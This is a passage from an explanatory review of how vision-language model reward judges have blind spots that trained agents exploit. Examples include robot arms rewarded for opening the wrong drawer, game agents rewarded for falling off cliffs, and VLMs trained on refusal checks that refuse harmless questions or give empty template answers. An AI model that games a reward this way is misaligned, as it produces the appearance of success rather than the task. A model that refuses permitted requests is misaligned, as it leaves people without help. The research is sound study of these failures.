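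For cameras that are far away, the size of the effect is easy to calculate. If the gripper misses the target by a distance $t$ along the first camera's line of sight, the first camera shows no error. The second shows an error of $t \sin\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two lines. If the reward subtracts the visible error and the two cameras count equally, the average penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, t \sin\varphi$$

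With the cameras at right angles, a miss of 0.2 units lowers the reward by 0.1. If they are only 10 degrees apart, the same miss lowers it by about 0.017, which noise in the judge's scores could easily hide. Two cameras that face each other across the target do not help, because they share one line of sight.

The students used a front view in half of their parallel simulations and a side view in the other half. The same policy learned from both, so over many episodes it was rewarded for positions that looked right on average across the two views. This works as long as the policy can't tell which camera is in use. If it could, it might learn to line up with whichever camera its reward came from.

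Success rose from 7% to 41%, and the clustering along the line of sight disappeared. If each figure comes from 100 episodes, the 95% intervals are roughly 3–14% and 32–51%, so chance differences between episodes can't explain the gap. Differences between training runs might explain some of it.

Cachet and colleagues also use several cameras, but they average each pose's scores across all the views. They give examples of humanoid poses that look acceptable from one side but badly wrong from another.

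In *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how adding camera views affected a humanoid that learned from a hand-written task reward and a VLM's scores for short videos. Going from one view to four raised the average return by almost 100 points out of a possible 1,000 on running, sliding and a hard version of sitting on a chair. Standing needed only one view. For the chair task, the two side views gave average returns of 659 and 724, compared with 528 and 452 for the other two. The researchers attribute the difference to the distance between robot and chair being easier to see from the side.

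More camera views did not always give better results. For running, one particular camera gave 875, while a random choice among four gave 749. These differences are rough because each result comes from three training runs that varied widely. The task reward had its own blind spot, since it was high whenever the robot was close to the chair, even if the robot was perched on the edge or sitting on a chair leg. The VLM's scores helped penalize these positions.

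Another camera would not have helped with the two coloured blocks, whose order is plain from any side.

### Ties and flat rewards

Agents also fail when the reward is too flat to learn from. The intended outcome may still score highest, but the states that lead to it all score about the same, so the agent rarely finds it. More exploration can help with a flat reward, but it makes the problem worse when the agent is exploiting a tie, as in World A.

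The Stanford students saw a flat reward in a different task, where an agent had to cross a small grid to a green square. CLIP gave the highest score to the picture with the agent on the green square, but its scores for the other squares ranged only from about 0.53 to 0.58. The agent moved erratically and never learned the task. It did not settle on a wrong outcome, unlike the arm, which repeatedly lined up with the camera.

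In *RMTL*, Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026) show that adding cameras does not fix a flat reward. They trained the Fetch arm to pick up a cube, using a sentence that described the finished task. For much of each episode, the gripper was so far from anything in the sentence that the score hardly changed. Training failed both with one camera and with the average of six.

Ateş and colleagues solved this by replacing the sentence with three, one each for approaching the cube, lining up with it and grasping it, and scoring the arm on one sentence at a time. Together with a schedule that began with easy starting positions, this raised success to about 98% over 1,000 test episodes, while an agent trained on the single sentence never succeeded. They also added a bonus for actually lifting the cube, computed from the simulator's measurements rather than from images. The single-sentence agent would also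 have received this bonus for a lift, so it very probably failed because it never found the right outcome, not because it found a wrong one that earned the same reward.

For the humanoid, the evidence is mixed. The brief moments of crossed arms and the signs of reward hacking with small encoders suggest ties. The effect of realistic colours on kneeling is ambiguous, since better pictures can both separate two poses and make the right one easier to reach. Rocamonde and colleagues plotted the scores of goal and non-goal pictures for kneeling, and the two groups moved further apart as the encoders grew. A similar plot for crossed arms, showing touching hands and plain standing separately, would settle whether there was a tie.

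The reaching arm probably had both problems. Even with two cameras, it failed in 59% of episodes, but 95% of its attempts ended within 0.12 units of the sphere. The second camera had removed the tie in depth, so these near misses more likely happened because Gemma-3's scores changed too little over the last few hundredths of a unit to guide the gripper to the sphere. The remedy for that would be a closer view or a finer scale of scores.

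## Game agents rewarded without regard to the order of steps

The humanoid and the reaching arm each had to finish in a certain pose or position, so a well-placed camera could show whether they had succeeded. Other tasks have several steps, such as fetching a key and then opening a door. A reward for such a task can also fail to reflect whether the agent did every step, and in what order.

*A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023) raised this problem for agents that learn a video game with written instructions. Earlier studies had reported that rewards for following instructions speed up learning, but Huang and colleagues thought this was because the comparison agents were weak. They expected such rewards to slow down an agent that explores well. A learned score for how well behaviour matches a sentence changes smoothly, so an agent told to cut down a tree might earn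 part of the reward for cutting something else.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, extended the argument to VLM rewards. They define a false positive as a reward for behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction, and a false negative as a missing reward for behaviour that does. An agent receives a false positive whether it earns the full reward for reaching a confusable alternative or a small reward for a near miss. In the second case the reward may still rank the outcomes correctly, so false positives don't always indicate a blind spot.

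### Trajectories played backwards and cut short

Huang and colleagues describe two blind spots, one of which is "state entanglement", where the score depends too much on shared words and too little on the resulting state. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" differ by one word, so behaviour that fits one instruction may score well for the other. This resembles CLIP's bag-of-words behaviour on still images.

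"Composition insensitivity" affects instructions with several parts. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may get a high score for only picking up the tool. An agent told to turn off machinery before maintaining it may score well even if it does the maintenance first, with the machinery still running.

To test for both problems, the researchers paired recorded trajectories with instructions and computed the cosine score for each pair. Some pairs matched and some did not. They made a third group by altering matched pairs in four ways:

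- They played the frames of the trajectory backwards.
- They negated the instruction, for example by putting "do not" in front of it.
- They joined two trajectories and their two instructions, then swapped the order of either the trajectories or the instructions.
- They joined two pairs in the same way, then removed half of either the trajectory or the instruction.

The altered pairs should have scored low, but they scored high in all three games tested, even though the researchers had included similar pairs as wrong answers when fine-tuning the encoders.

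Swapped order and half-finished trajectories give the clearest evidence of a fault. Some other alterations are weaker tests because the trajectory can still fulfil the instruction. An agent that jumps over a skull still jumps over it when the recording runs backwards, and a trajectory that fulfils two instructions also fulfils the first one alone.

Blindness to negation probably had little effect on the agents in this study. The example Montezuma instructions are all positive commands, such as "climb down the middle ladder", so an agent following them would never earn a reward for doing something forbidden. But if someone reused the reward with instructions about what to avoid, the fault could matter a great deal.

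### Training in three games

The agents played Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game; Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and avoids traps; and a Minigrid task that requires visiting objects in a set order. Huang and colleagues tried two encoders, CLIP and X-CLIP, and fine-tuned both on game images. X-CLIP had already been trained on captioned videos but did no better, so they used CLIP in the training runs.

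They built two reward models on it. Pixl2R compares the latest frame with the instruction, so it can't detect the order of earlier steps unless the frame shows a trace of them, such as an empty spot where the key used to be. ELLM- compares the instruction with changes over several recent frames.

Both reward models work through a list of instructions one at a time. At each step the agent receives the cosine score for the current instruction, and once these scores add up to 2, the system moves on to the next. This procedure has its own blind spot, because an agent that scores 0.25 at every step gets through an instruction in eight steps whether or not it has done what the instruction asked. The list therefore enforces the order of instructions only as well as the scores detect that each one is finished.

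All the agents used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For comparison, one agent had no VLM reward and instead used DEIR, a method that gives a bonus for unfamiliar observations. Huang and colleagues measured success from the games' internal variables, with the formula

$$\text{Score} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\ln(1+s_k)\Big) - 1$$

where $s_k$ is the success rate on instruction $k$ and $N$ is the number of instructions.

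| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 0.151 | 25.0 | 16.9 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.6 | 19.8 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.4 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 31.0 | 11.9 |

The VLM rewards alone did no better than PPO in any game, and they did clearly worse in Minigrid and Crafter. In Minigrid, adding the VLM reward Pixl2R to DEIR reduced the score from 55.6 to 17.4, so the VLM reward seems to have drawn the agent away from things it would otherwise have learned. The Montezuma differences are too small to mean much. If the success rates are in percent, an agent that always completed three or four of the 97 instructions, and none of the others, would score about 0.174.

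Maps of where the agents collected their rewards showed both kinds of error. In Montezuma's Revenge, falling off cliffs was a common source of false positives. Agents also tended to do whatever earned rewards most easily, such as moving in a certain direction, instead of the well-timed actions the game requires.

Blind spots can't explain all the damage. In Crafter, the researchers gave the agent a fixed sequence of instructions for mining a diamond, which did not cover zombie attacks. They found that this sequence hindered the agent, and it might have done so even with a perfect reward. Minigrid's abstract shapes also look very different from the photographs CLIP was trained on, so many of its scores there were probably just noisy.

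Tests of the encoder gave little warning of these problems. For Crafter, Huang and colleagues report a precision of 0.98, meaning that 98% of the recorded pairs the encoder accepted were correct. That figure is doubtful because their F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of correct pairs accepted, imply a precision of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Even if the figure were right, it would be weak evidence about training, because it was measured on expert recordings and a novice agent does many things that no expert does. The EPIC distance in the humanoid study had a similar weakness.

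### Errors added on purpose

Real VLM rewards contain both kinds of error, so Huang and colleagues separated them by building artificial rewards from the game's internal variables. One version removed the reward from x% of the places that should have had one. Another kept every correct reward but added a one-time reward of 0.1 at places covering x% of the map. The added rewards reduced the final score more than the missing ones did.

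This comparison is uneven because a map has many more places than subgoals. Suppose a map has 1,000 places and ten subgoals worth 1 point each. At 20%, the false-negative version removes 2 points of correct reward, while the false-positive version adds as many as 20 points of wrong reward, twice the total for all the subgoals. The experiment shows that many small false positives can do serious harm, but it doesn't show that one false positive does more harm than one false negative.

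Another experiment shows more clearly what happens when a reward ignores order. It used parts of Montezuma's Revenge in which the agent had to leave a room through a certain door. A method called RND gave every agent in the table below a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states. The third column gives the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent learns sooner.

| Reward for following instructions | Reached the exit | Area under the learning curve |
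|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0.608 |
| Also gives a small reward near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Ignores the order of instructions | 16.7% | 0.051 |

The small rewards near targets encouraged the agent to fall off a cliff, since it could pass close enough to a target on the way down to earn one. When the reward ignored the order of the steps, the agent kept trying to follow the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without first getting the key that opens it. The exploration bonus was not enough to stop this.

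With the perfect reward, an agent without the bonus also reached the exit every time, but its learning-curve area was only 0.287. The exploring agent had found a shortcut, jumping straight to a rope instead of taking the ladder and conveyor belt in the instructions. So even an error-free reward for following instructions can slow an agent down if the instructions describe a slow route.

Random errors may be much less harmful than blind spots. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained a language model on mathematics problems and flipped 40% of the reward function's outputs, and the model still learned quickly. If the flips are random and the rewards are 0 and 1, a correct answer earns 0.6 on average and a wrong one earns 0.4. An agent can detect this smaller difference over many attempts, whereas a blind spot leaves no difference to detect.

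### Why overestimates slow learning

Huang and colleagues' theorem builds on a 2021 result by Cheng and colleagues about rewards that act as estimates of future success. An agent that has followed more of its instructions should be closer to the goal, so a reward for following them implies an estimate of how much its current state is worth. A false positive makes that estimate too high.

For example, suppose reaching the exit is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and an agent stands ten steps from the locked door without the key. If the reward treats the key as already collected, the state appears to be worth $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90. If the agent needs 60 steps because it has to go back for the key, the true value is $0.99^{60}$, or about 0.55.

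The theorem splits the gap between the agent and the best possible policy into two parts, one due to imperfect training under the modified reward and the other due to the modified reward itself. It then gives an upper limit on the second part. This limit depends on how far the estimates are too low along the best route and too high along the route the agent takes. If the estimates meet a condition that rules out overestimation, the agent's own route can't increase this limit. A single false positive can break this condition.

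The result concerns an upper limit, so it gives a reason why false positives could slow learning more but doesn't prove that they always do. Estimates that are too low also raise part of the limit. The researchers had earlier tried to prove the point by comparing the average rewards of good and bad trajectories, much as in their 2023 paper. After a reviewer found that analysis problematic, they kept it in an appendix and marked it as deprecated.

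### A reward that is mostly zero

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose a reward that they call BiMI, short for binary mutual information:

$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[s \geq \hat q] - p,\; 0\big)$$

Here $s$ is the VLM's score for the agent's trajectory and the current instruction. The bracket is 1 if $s$ reaches the threshold $\hat q$ and 0 otherwise. The researchers choose the threshold so that about 90% of correct pairs in a calibration set reach it. The agent receives the reward once and then moves on to the next instruction, so it can no longer get through an instruction by accumulating small scores.

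Here $p$ is the fraction of the VLM's scores for this instruction that passed the threshold in the previous round of training. If 80% of the agent's steps passed the threshold for "climbing the ladder", the reward would fall from 1 to 0.2.

The threshold helps with near misses that score somewhat lower than the intended behaviour. It can't separate the intended outcome from a confusable alternative with the same score, since both pass or both fail. Subtracting $p$ lowers the reward for an alternative that comes up constantly, but it does the same to correct behaviour that comes up constantly. In Crafter, where an agent must drink water repeatedly to survive, this subtraction lowered the scores.

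BiMI improved the average score by 67% with Pixl2R and by 22% with ELLM-, which averages to 44.5%. These figures compare each reward model with and without BiMI, and average the percentage changes over the three games:

| Change in score with BiMI | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R | +14% | +199% | −15% |
| ELLM- | +4% | +74% | −12% |

All of the average gain comes from Minigrid. In the other two games, the four changes average about −2%. Neither reward model with BiMI beat the exploration-only agent in any game. Combining BiMI with the exploration bonus worked better, with scores of 0.267 and 0.279 in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 0.174 for exploration alone. In Minigrid the combination was about as good as exploration alone, and in Crafter it was still much worse.

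### Half-finished sequences are hard to avoid

A sequence of steps can be confused with many more alternatives than a single arrangement of two blocks can. With three steps, there are 15 ways to do at least one of them without repeating any, and only one is the intended sequence. With five steps, there are 325. A reward that ignores both order and missing steps can give many of these the same score.

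Some of these alternatives are also very hard to keep out of training. No device like the screw in World B can prevent half-finished sequences, because an agent has to pass through them to complete all the steps. If picking up the tool already earns the full reward for "pick up a tool, then fix a machine", every agent that picks it up will exploit the blind spot, including one that would have gone on to fix the machine.

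Designers can sometimes prevent the agent from taking steps in the wrong order. If each room opens only after the agent finishes the previous one, the agent can't do the rooms out of order, so a reward that ignores their order has a blind spot that is never tested. In Montezuma's Revenge, the locked door stops the agent from leaving without the key, but the agent can still walk to the door without it and earn a reward there.

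Most of the harm that Huang and colleagues measured was failure to learn. The agents completed fewer instructions or did not reach the exit. Anyone with access to the game's internal variables can see this, but someone who looked only at the VLM reward might have missed it, since the agents were collecting that reward for falling off cliffs.

The agent that kept walking to the locked door comes closest to competent pursuit of a wrong goal, but it was stuck on a strategy that did badly even by the faulty reward. Although that reward ignored the order of steps, it gave the maximum total only to an agent that completed every instruction. Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the failed runs ended with the agent stuck near the door.

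These experiments are good evidence that false positives can disrupt learning. But none of them tested whether an agent that had learned the game well would pursue a different goal in a new situation, and they do not show what a more capable agent would learn from the same rewards.

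## Generative models as judges of robots and of other models

Many of the blind spots in contrastive encoders come from comparing two separate vectors. A generative judge processes the frames and the instruction together, so it could in principle check whether the blocks are stacked in the order the instruction describes. Gemma-3 was also a generative judge, and it rewarded a robot arm for lining up with the camera, but its prompt specified measuring distance in the flat image. Researchers have since tested stronger judges, including some trained specifically to score robots.

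### Scores for robot videos

For a benchmark released in January 2026, Lee and colleagues collected 2,831 videos of real robots. Each video has an instruction and a human-checked progress score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion). They measured how far, on average, the scores of 22 models were from the human-checked scores.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B, trained by Lee and colleagues | 0.665 |
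| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B (last place) | 1.607 |

The models were also uneven. Gemini 3 Pro had an average error of 0.37 on one group of videos and 1.49 on another.

Collections of robot videos contain mostly successes, so Lee and colleagues had to create failed examples to train RoboReward. They cut some successful videos short and paired others with instructions the robot had not carried out. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot could serve as a failed attempt at cleaning the pot. Without these examples, the average error of a smaller version of RoboReward rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

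They also used the judges to train a real arm, which received one reward at the end of each attempt. The table gives its success rates over 20 trials per task.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Pull out a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Google DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on robotics data, partly to estimate progress, but it made mistakes a person would easily catch. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left a drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. It also gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper was still holding a toy above a towel. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the video of the closed drawer, it reported that the gripper had closed around the handle and dragged the box. They suggest the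 model fills in a typical story from partial evidence.

Three examples are too few to show whether these are blind spots or occasional errors. The two drawer scores are wrong in opposite directions, which could easily be noise. The hovering toy is more likely to be a blind spot, because a toy just above a towel can look much like one resting on it.

### A wrong drawer that scores like the right one

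A judge's average error, like EPIC distance, can be low despite a serious blind spot if few of the test videos show the wrong outcome.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how this kind of fault affects training. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. At first it succeeded in 17% of attempts, and in another 14% it failed but opened the upper drawer further. The researchers then trained it with different rewards. One came from Robometer, a judge built for robots, which estimates the probability of success from eight frames. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

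| Reward | Right drawer | Wrong drawer only |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own measure of the task | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The effect carried over to a real arm, which opened only the wrong drawer in 8% of trials before this training, 24% after training with Robometer and 10% after training with the simulator's measure.

Judged by success rate alone, the robot improved. Robometer also looked accurate before training. Given a random success and a random failure from the robot's early attempts, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than guessing. The overall figure was high because in most failures the robot had made little progress with either drawer.

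Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula from the block example for training with a penalty of strength $\beta$. Let $p_c$ be the probability of outcome $c$, $\bar r_c$ the average reward for that outcome, and $\bar r$ the average over all attempts. While the penalty is strong enough to keep the policy close to where it started,

$$\frac{d \log p_c}{d(1/\beta)} = \bar r_c - \bar r$$

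An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above average. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for the right drawer, 0.61 for the wrong one and 0.32 across all attempts, so both outcomes became more common, while attempts that achieved little became rarer. The wrong drawer did not have to score as high as the right one for this to happen.

Partial credit can cause the same problem. The guidelines that Lee and colleagues used to check their labels allow a 3 when the robot handles the wrong object. Suppose a judge gave the drawer robot 5 for the right drawer, 3 for the wrong one and 1 for anything else. At the robot's starting success rates, the average score would be about 2. The wrong drawer scores above that, so it would at first become more common. Stronger optimisation would eventually favour the right drawer, which scores higher. RoboReward 8B gave much more than partial credit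 here, averaging 0.95 out of 1 for both drawers.

### Right cube, wrong reason

In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues had the robot put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a cube of nearly the same red nearby. The starting policy picked a cube by its position. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was.

When the correct cube was in the first position, training with Robometer raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. With the two cubes swapped, training with the same judge eliminated wrong stacks and raised success to 88%. An engineer who saw only the second arrangement might conclude that the judge and the robot could distinguish the cubes. If the robot still chose by position, it would stack the wrong cube once someone swapped them back.

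The researchers had predicted both results from a simple check. They ran the untrained policy, labelled the outcomes, and compared the judge's average score for wrong objects with its average for the outcomes that wrong objects could displace. Those outcomes are all attempts for the drawer and the correct stacks for the cubes. The check predicted the result correctly in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. However, it can only cover a wrong outcome that a person thinks to label and that the policy produces at least once.

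They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started. The judge then scores new pictures of the scene, so a robot that moved the wrong cube appears to have done nothing. In the arrangement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, this change eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. On a real table, someone would have to move the objects back by hand.

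### High rewards for an unfinished nut assembly

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. At every step, an 8-billion-parameter version of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL gave a reward of 1 if it judged the task complete and 0 otherwise. The arm collected more reward as training went on but never completed the task.

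The judge's errors on three expert demonstrations help explain this. The researchers cut each demonstration into clips ending at successive moments. The judge accepted 5.3% of clips in which the task was unfinished, but only 0.6% of those in which it was finished. This is worse than a blind spot, because on these clips unfinished assemblies received almost nine times as much reward on average as finished ones.

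To repair the judge, Gumbsch and colleagues left the model alone and changed its instruction. A second VLM looked at a demonstration and some of the judge's mistakes, then rewrote the instruction. The system kept the new version if it increased

$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR}$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. It tried 100 rewrites in each of ten runs.

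| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before and after | Finished clips accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |

For the nut, the repaired judge still missed about six in seven finished assemblies. The formula hardly penalises this. A judge that rejected everything would score 1.00, the chosen instruction scored about 1.001, and a perfect one would score 1.01.

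Even so, the new instructions made better rewards. With one reward at the end of each attempt, they improved learning across four simulated tasks, including the nut, and raised success by up to 40%. A real arm learned to put a lid on a pot about as well with these rewards as with the true reward. An agent can apparently learn from a judge that misses many successes, as long as the judge rarely rewards failures.

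The repair has only been shown to reject the unfinished states in expert demonstrations, which don't include failures such as dropping the nut beside the peg. Some of the new instructions also have faults. One of the three that the system found for closing a box with its lid omits the lid and accepts any final picture in which the gripper has lifted the box and a green dot is visible on top. Agents trained with the three instructions reached similar success rates, so this loophole may not have come up often. If no agent ever lifted an open box that passed the test, the rewrite created a blind spot that went untested.

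### When the policy is itself a vision-language model

In the robot experiments, a VLM supplied the reward. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained VLMs, and rewarded them mostly with fixed automated checks. The models were versions of Qwen3-VL with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each received a picture and a question, and had to answer harmless questions and refuse dangerous ones.

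The simplest check looks for refusal phrases and compares the result with a label for the question's risk. On a dangerous question, refusing earns 3 points and answering loses 3. On a harmless one, answering earns 1.5 and refusing loses 1.5. The check ignores the picture and whether the answer is correct, so a good answer and a useless one get the same score. Small adjustments for length then favor the useless one. Each word subtracts 0.01 points, and replies of more than five words get a bonus of 0.1. A good 100-word answer to a harmless question therefore earns 0.6, while an empty six-word answer earns 1.54.

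The same check also favors refusal when a model can't distinguish dangerous questions from safe ones. About 36% of the training questions were dangerous, so refusing everything would earn an average of 0.12 points before these adjustments, while answering everything would lose 0.12.

A second check adds points for using words from a reference answer. A third adds points for naming things in the picture and subtracts points for words that appear neither in the reference answer nor in a list of the picture's contents. Yao and colleagues group the resulting failures into three overlapping categories:

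- Decision hacking, such as refusing a harmless question.
- Evidence hacking, where the model names things in the picture without basing its answer on them.
- Reward-form hacking, where it gives the same high-scoring template whatever the question.

A much larger VLM, with 235 billion parameters, judged how many of the trained models' replies were hacking.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
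| Refusal check | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With words from the reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With words for the picture as well | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, even though each row uses the same faulty reward for every size. With the refusal check, even the 32-billion-parameter model gave worse replies in 55% of cases than it had before reinforcement learning. Larger models may hack less because they start with better answers, and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy preserves some of them.

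Rewarding words about the picture made hacking more common at every model size, since a model can mention a knife without understanding what the picture shows. On questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced this word count with a judgement from the 235-billion-parameter VLM, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the check is reliable. That seems plausible, but the two comparisons used different tasks. They also used the same VLM to detect hacking, so its blind spots could affect both the training and the measured hacking rate.

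### Robot judges in late 2026

In November 2026, Liang, Lin and colleagues published *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, which surveys 114 methods and tests 27 judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. For the tests, they labelled 1,117 videos of real robots with what the robot had achieved at each moment.

The best judges are now good at comparing whole attempts. Among attempts at the same task, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, while a random choice would be right less than half the time. Judges were much worse at noticing when a robot lost progress during an attempt. GPT-6.1 Sol caught 36% of these losses when it compared two frames at a time, but it also raised many false alarms. When it scored a whole sequence, it raised few false alarms but caught only 24% of the losses.

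Generative judges still have trouble with spatial relations. General-purpose VLMs often lowered their estimate of a robot's progress when it dropped something, but when it put an object in the wrong place, they did so hardly more often than at other times. Specialised robot judges did better, but none caught more than half of these misplacements. Liang and colleagues point out that a wrong placement looks like progress unless the judge checks the destination against the instruction. On their test of such errors, which also includes steps done in the wrong order, most judges did worse than a rule that always predicts progress.

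Some attempts look right but have no effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper or pressing a switch that doesn't flip. The researchers grouped these failures with wrong placements and similar errors. GPT-6.1 Sol and Robometer scored few of the failures in this group as high as a typical success, while three other judges scored at least half of them that high. Robometer still rewarded the wrong drawer, so a good result on a general test gives little evidence about how a judge will score one particular pair of outcomes.

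No judge had a way to report that the camera hadn't shown enough. Even when the view contained no evidence about the task, most judges that compared pairs of frames reported progress. Extra cameras helped some judges, mainly those with a separate input for each view.

Making a judge larger has had mixed effects. On the benchmark of Lee and colleagues, the average error of the older Qwen2.5-VL fell from 1.607 at 3 billion parameters to 0.991 at 72 billion. But in the newer Qwen3-VL series, the 30-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one, and GPT-5 mini did better than GPT-5. Gumbsch and colleagues tried a judge four times as large and found that it helped little or made learning worse. Liang and colleagues found little difference between larger and smaller versions of the same judge, and put more hope in training on real failures. These results are less encouraging than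 those with CLIP, where the humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest encoder.

### How often training meets the ties that remain

Developers can fix only the mistakes they know about, and common mistakes turn up more often in benchmarks and training runs. As a judge improves, its common ties are therefore likely to disappear first. The remaining ties would involve rarer outcomes that agents seldom reach in training, so agents would exploit fewer blind spots, and untested ones would make up a larger share of those that remain.

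Some evidence fits this argument. Liang and colleagues found that wrong destinations and actions that have no effect are rare in ordinary robot attempts, so they had to gather examples deliberately. The general-purpose VLMs were better at noticing drops, which are more common. But drops are also easier to see, so their frequency may not be the reason. The videos are of existing policies, and an agent learning from the judge may make these mistakes at a different rate.

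The drawer and cube experiments are evidence against a shift towards untested blind spots. The starting policies chose the wrong object in 14% to 20% of attempts, so the blind spot concerned a common outcome. RoboReward 8B had this blind spot even though its training included videos with deliberately mismatched instructions. The shift is still only an argument, because none of these studies trains the same agent with a weaker and a stronger judge and counts how often it reaches the remaining ties.

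Whether a rare outcome appears in training also depends on how long training lasts. Luo and colleagues used at most 512 attempts for their check and 5,040 for each training run. An outcome that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has a 60% chance of being absent from 512 attempts, but only a 0.6% chance of being absent from 5,040, so the check would often miss it and it would then appear in training. If the outcome occurred once in 100,000 attempts and its frequency stayed the same, about 95% of training runs would never include it.

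An agent that a few times reaches a wrong outcome rewarded as highly as the right one may not learn to exploit the tie. If training penalizes departures from the starting policy, a wrong outcome that starts at 0.1% would remain about 170 times less common than an equally rewarded right outcome that starts at 17%. The wrong outcome could still become the more common one if the judge scored it slightly higher, as Robometer did with cubes from one position, or if the agent could reach it sooner.

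## Maze agents that choose between colour and shape

When training never includes the alternative that an agent could confuse with the intended goal, the agent's inductive bias determines which goal it learns. The best evidence of how this happens comes from small mazes in which researchers gave agents a correct reward, left the alternative out of training and introduced it afterwards. The humanoid, the reaching arm and the game agents don't provide this evidence because they could all reach a wrong outcome during training.

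### Coins, keys and yellow lines

Langosco and colleagues ran the first such experiments. They made the wall at the end of each level in the platform game CoinRun permeable to learn what their agent was running towards when it ignored the coin. The agent kept going through the wall all 114 times it got there, so "move right" describes its goal better than "go to the wall".

The agent had an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates future reward. They learned together in one training run with the same reward, but ended up with different wrong goals. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

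In another game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that are easier to detect than the intended one, or that come up more often on the way to a reward, as keys do here.

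A maze experiment tested whether an agent would follow colour or shape. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. The researchers then replaced the yellow line with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. It seemed to prefer colour to shape.

### A hundred agents in a five-by-five maze

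In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) looked for the cause of this preference. They began with the original code and noticed that the game shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent receives it. This made the line disappear about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time.

That alone would favour the gem. If the two objects disappear independently and an agent heads for whichever one it can see, picking at random when it sees both or neither, it reaches the gem first about 65% of the time. So visibility could explain part of the 89%, but probably not all of it.

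To remove such differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler, five-by-five maze with no dead ends, so an agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. They also redrew the objects in pure colours. A training run now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to train 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which determined the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Each agent trained for 10 million steps and then faced the same 1,000 test mazes.

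The researchers recorded which object each agent reached first and how long it took. A trained agent needed about 4 steps on average, while one that moved at random needed 96. Episode length therefore shows whether an agent with an unexpected preference can still navigate the maze.

An agent can also step on one object by accident while heading for the other. When one of the two objects was invisible, agents stepped on it first about 20% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore count 80% as a full preference. If an agent heads for the gem in a share $q$ of mazes, it should reach the gem first in a share of about

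$$0.8\,q + 0.2\,(1-q)$$

A measured 65%, for example, would mean that the agent heads for the gem three times out of four.

### Red, green and blue lines

Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. Several had no preference but still navigated well. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents now preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. This change should have made little difference if the agents simply valued yellow. With a blue line, some agents took much longer to reach either object.

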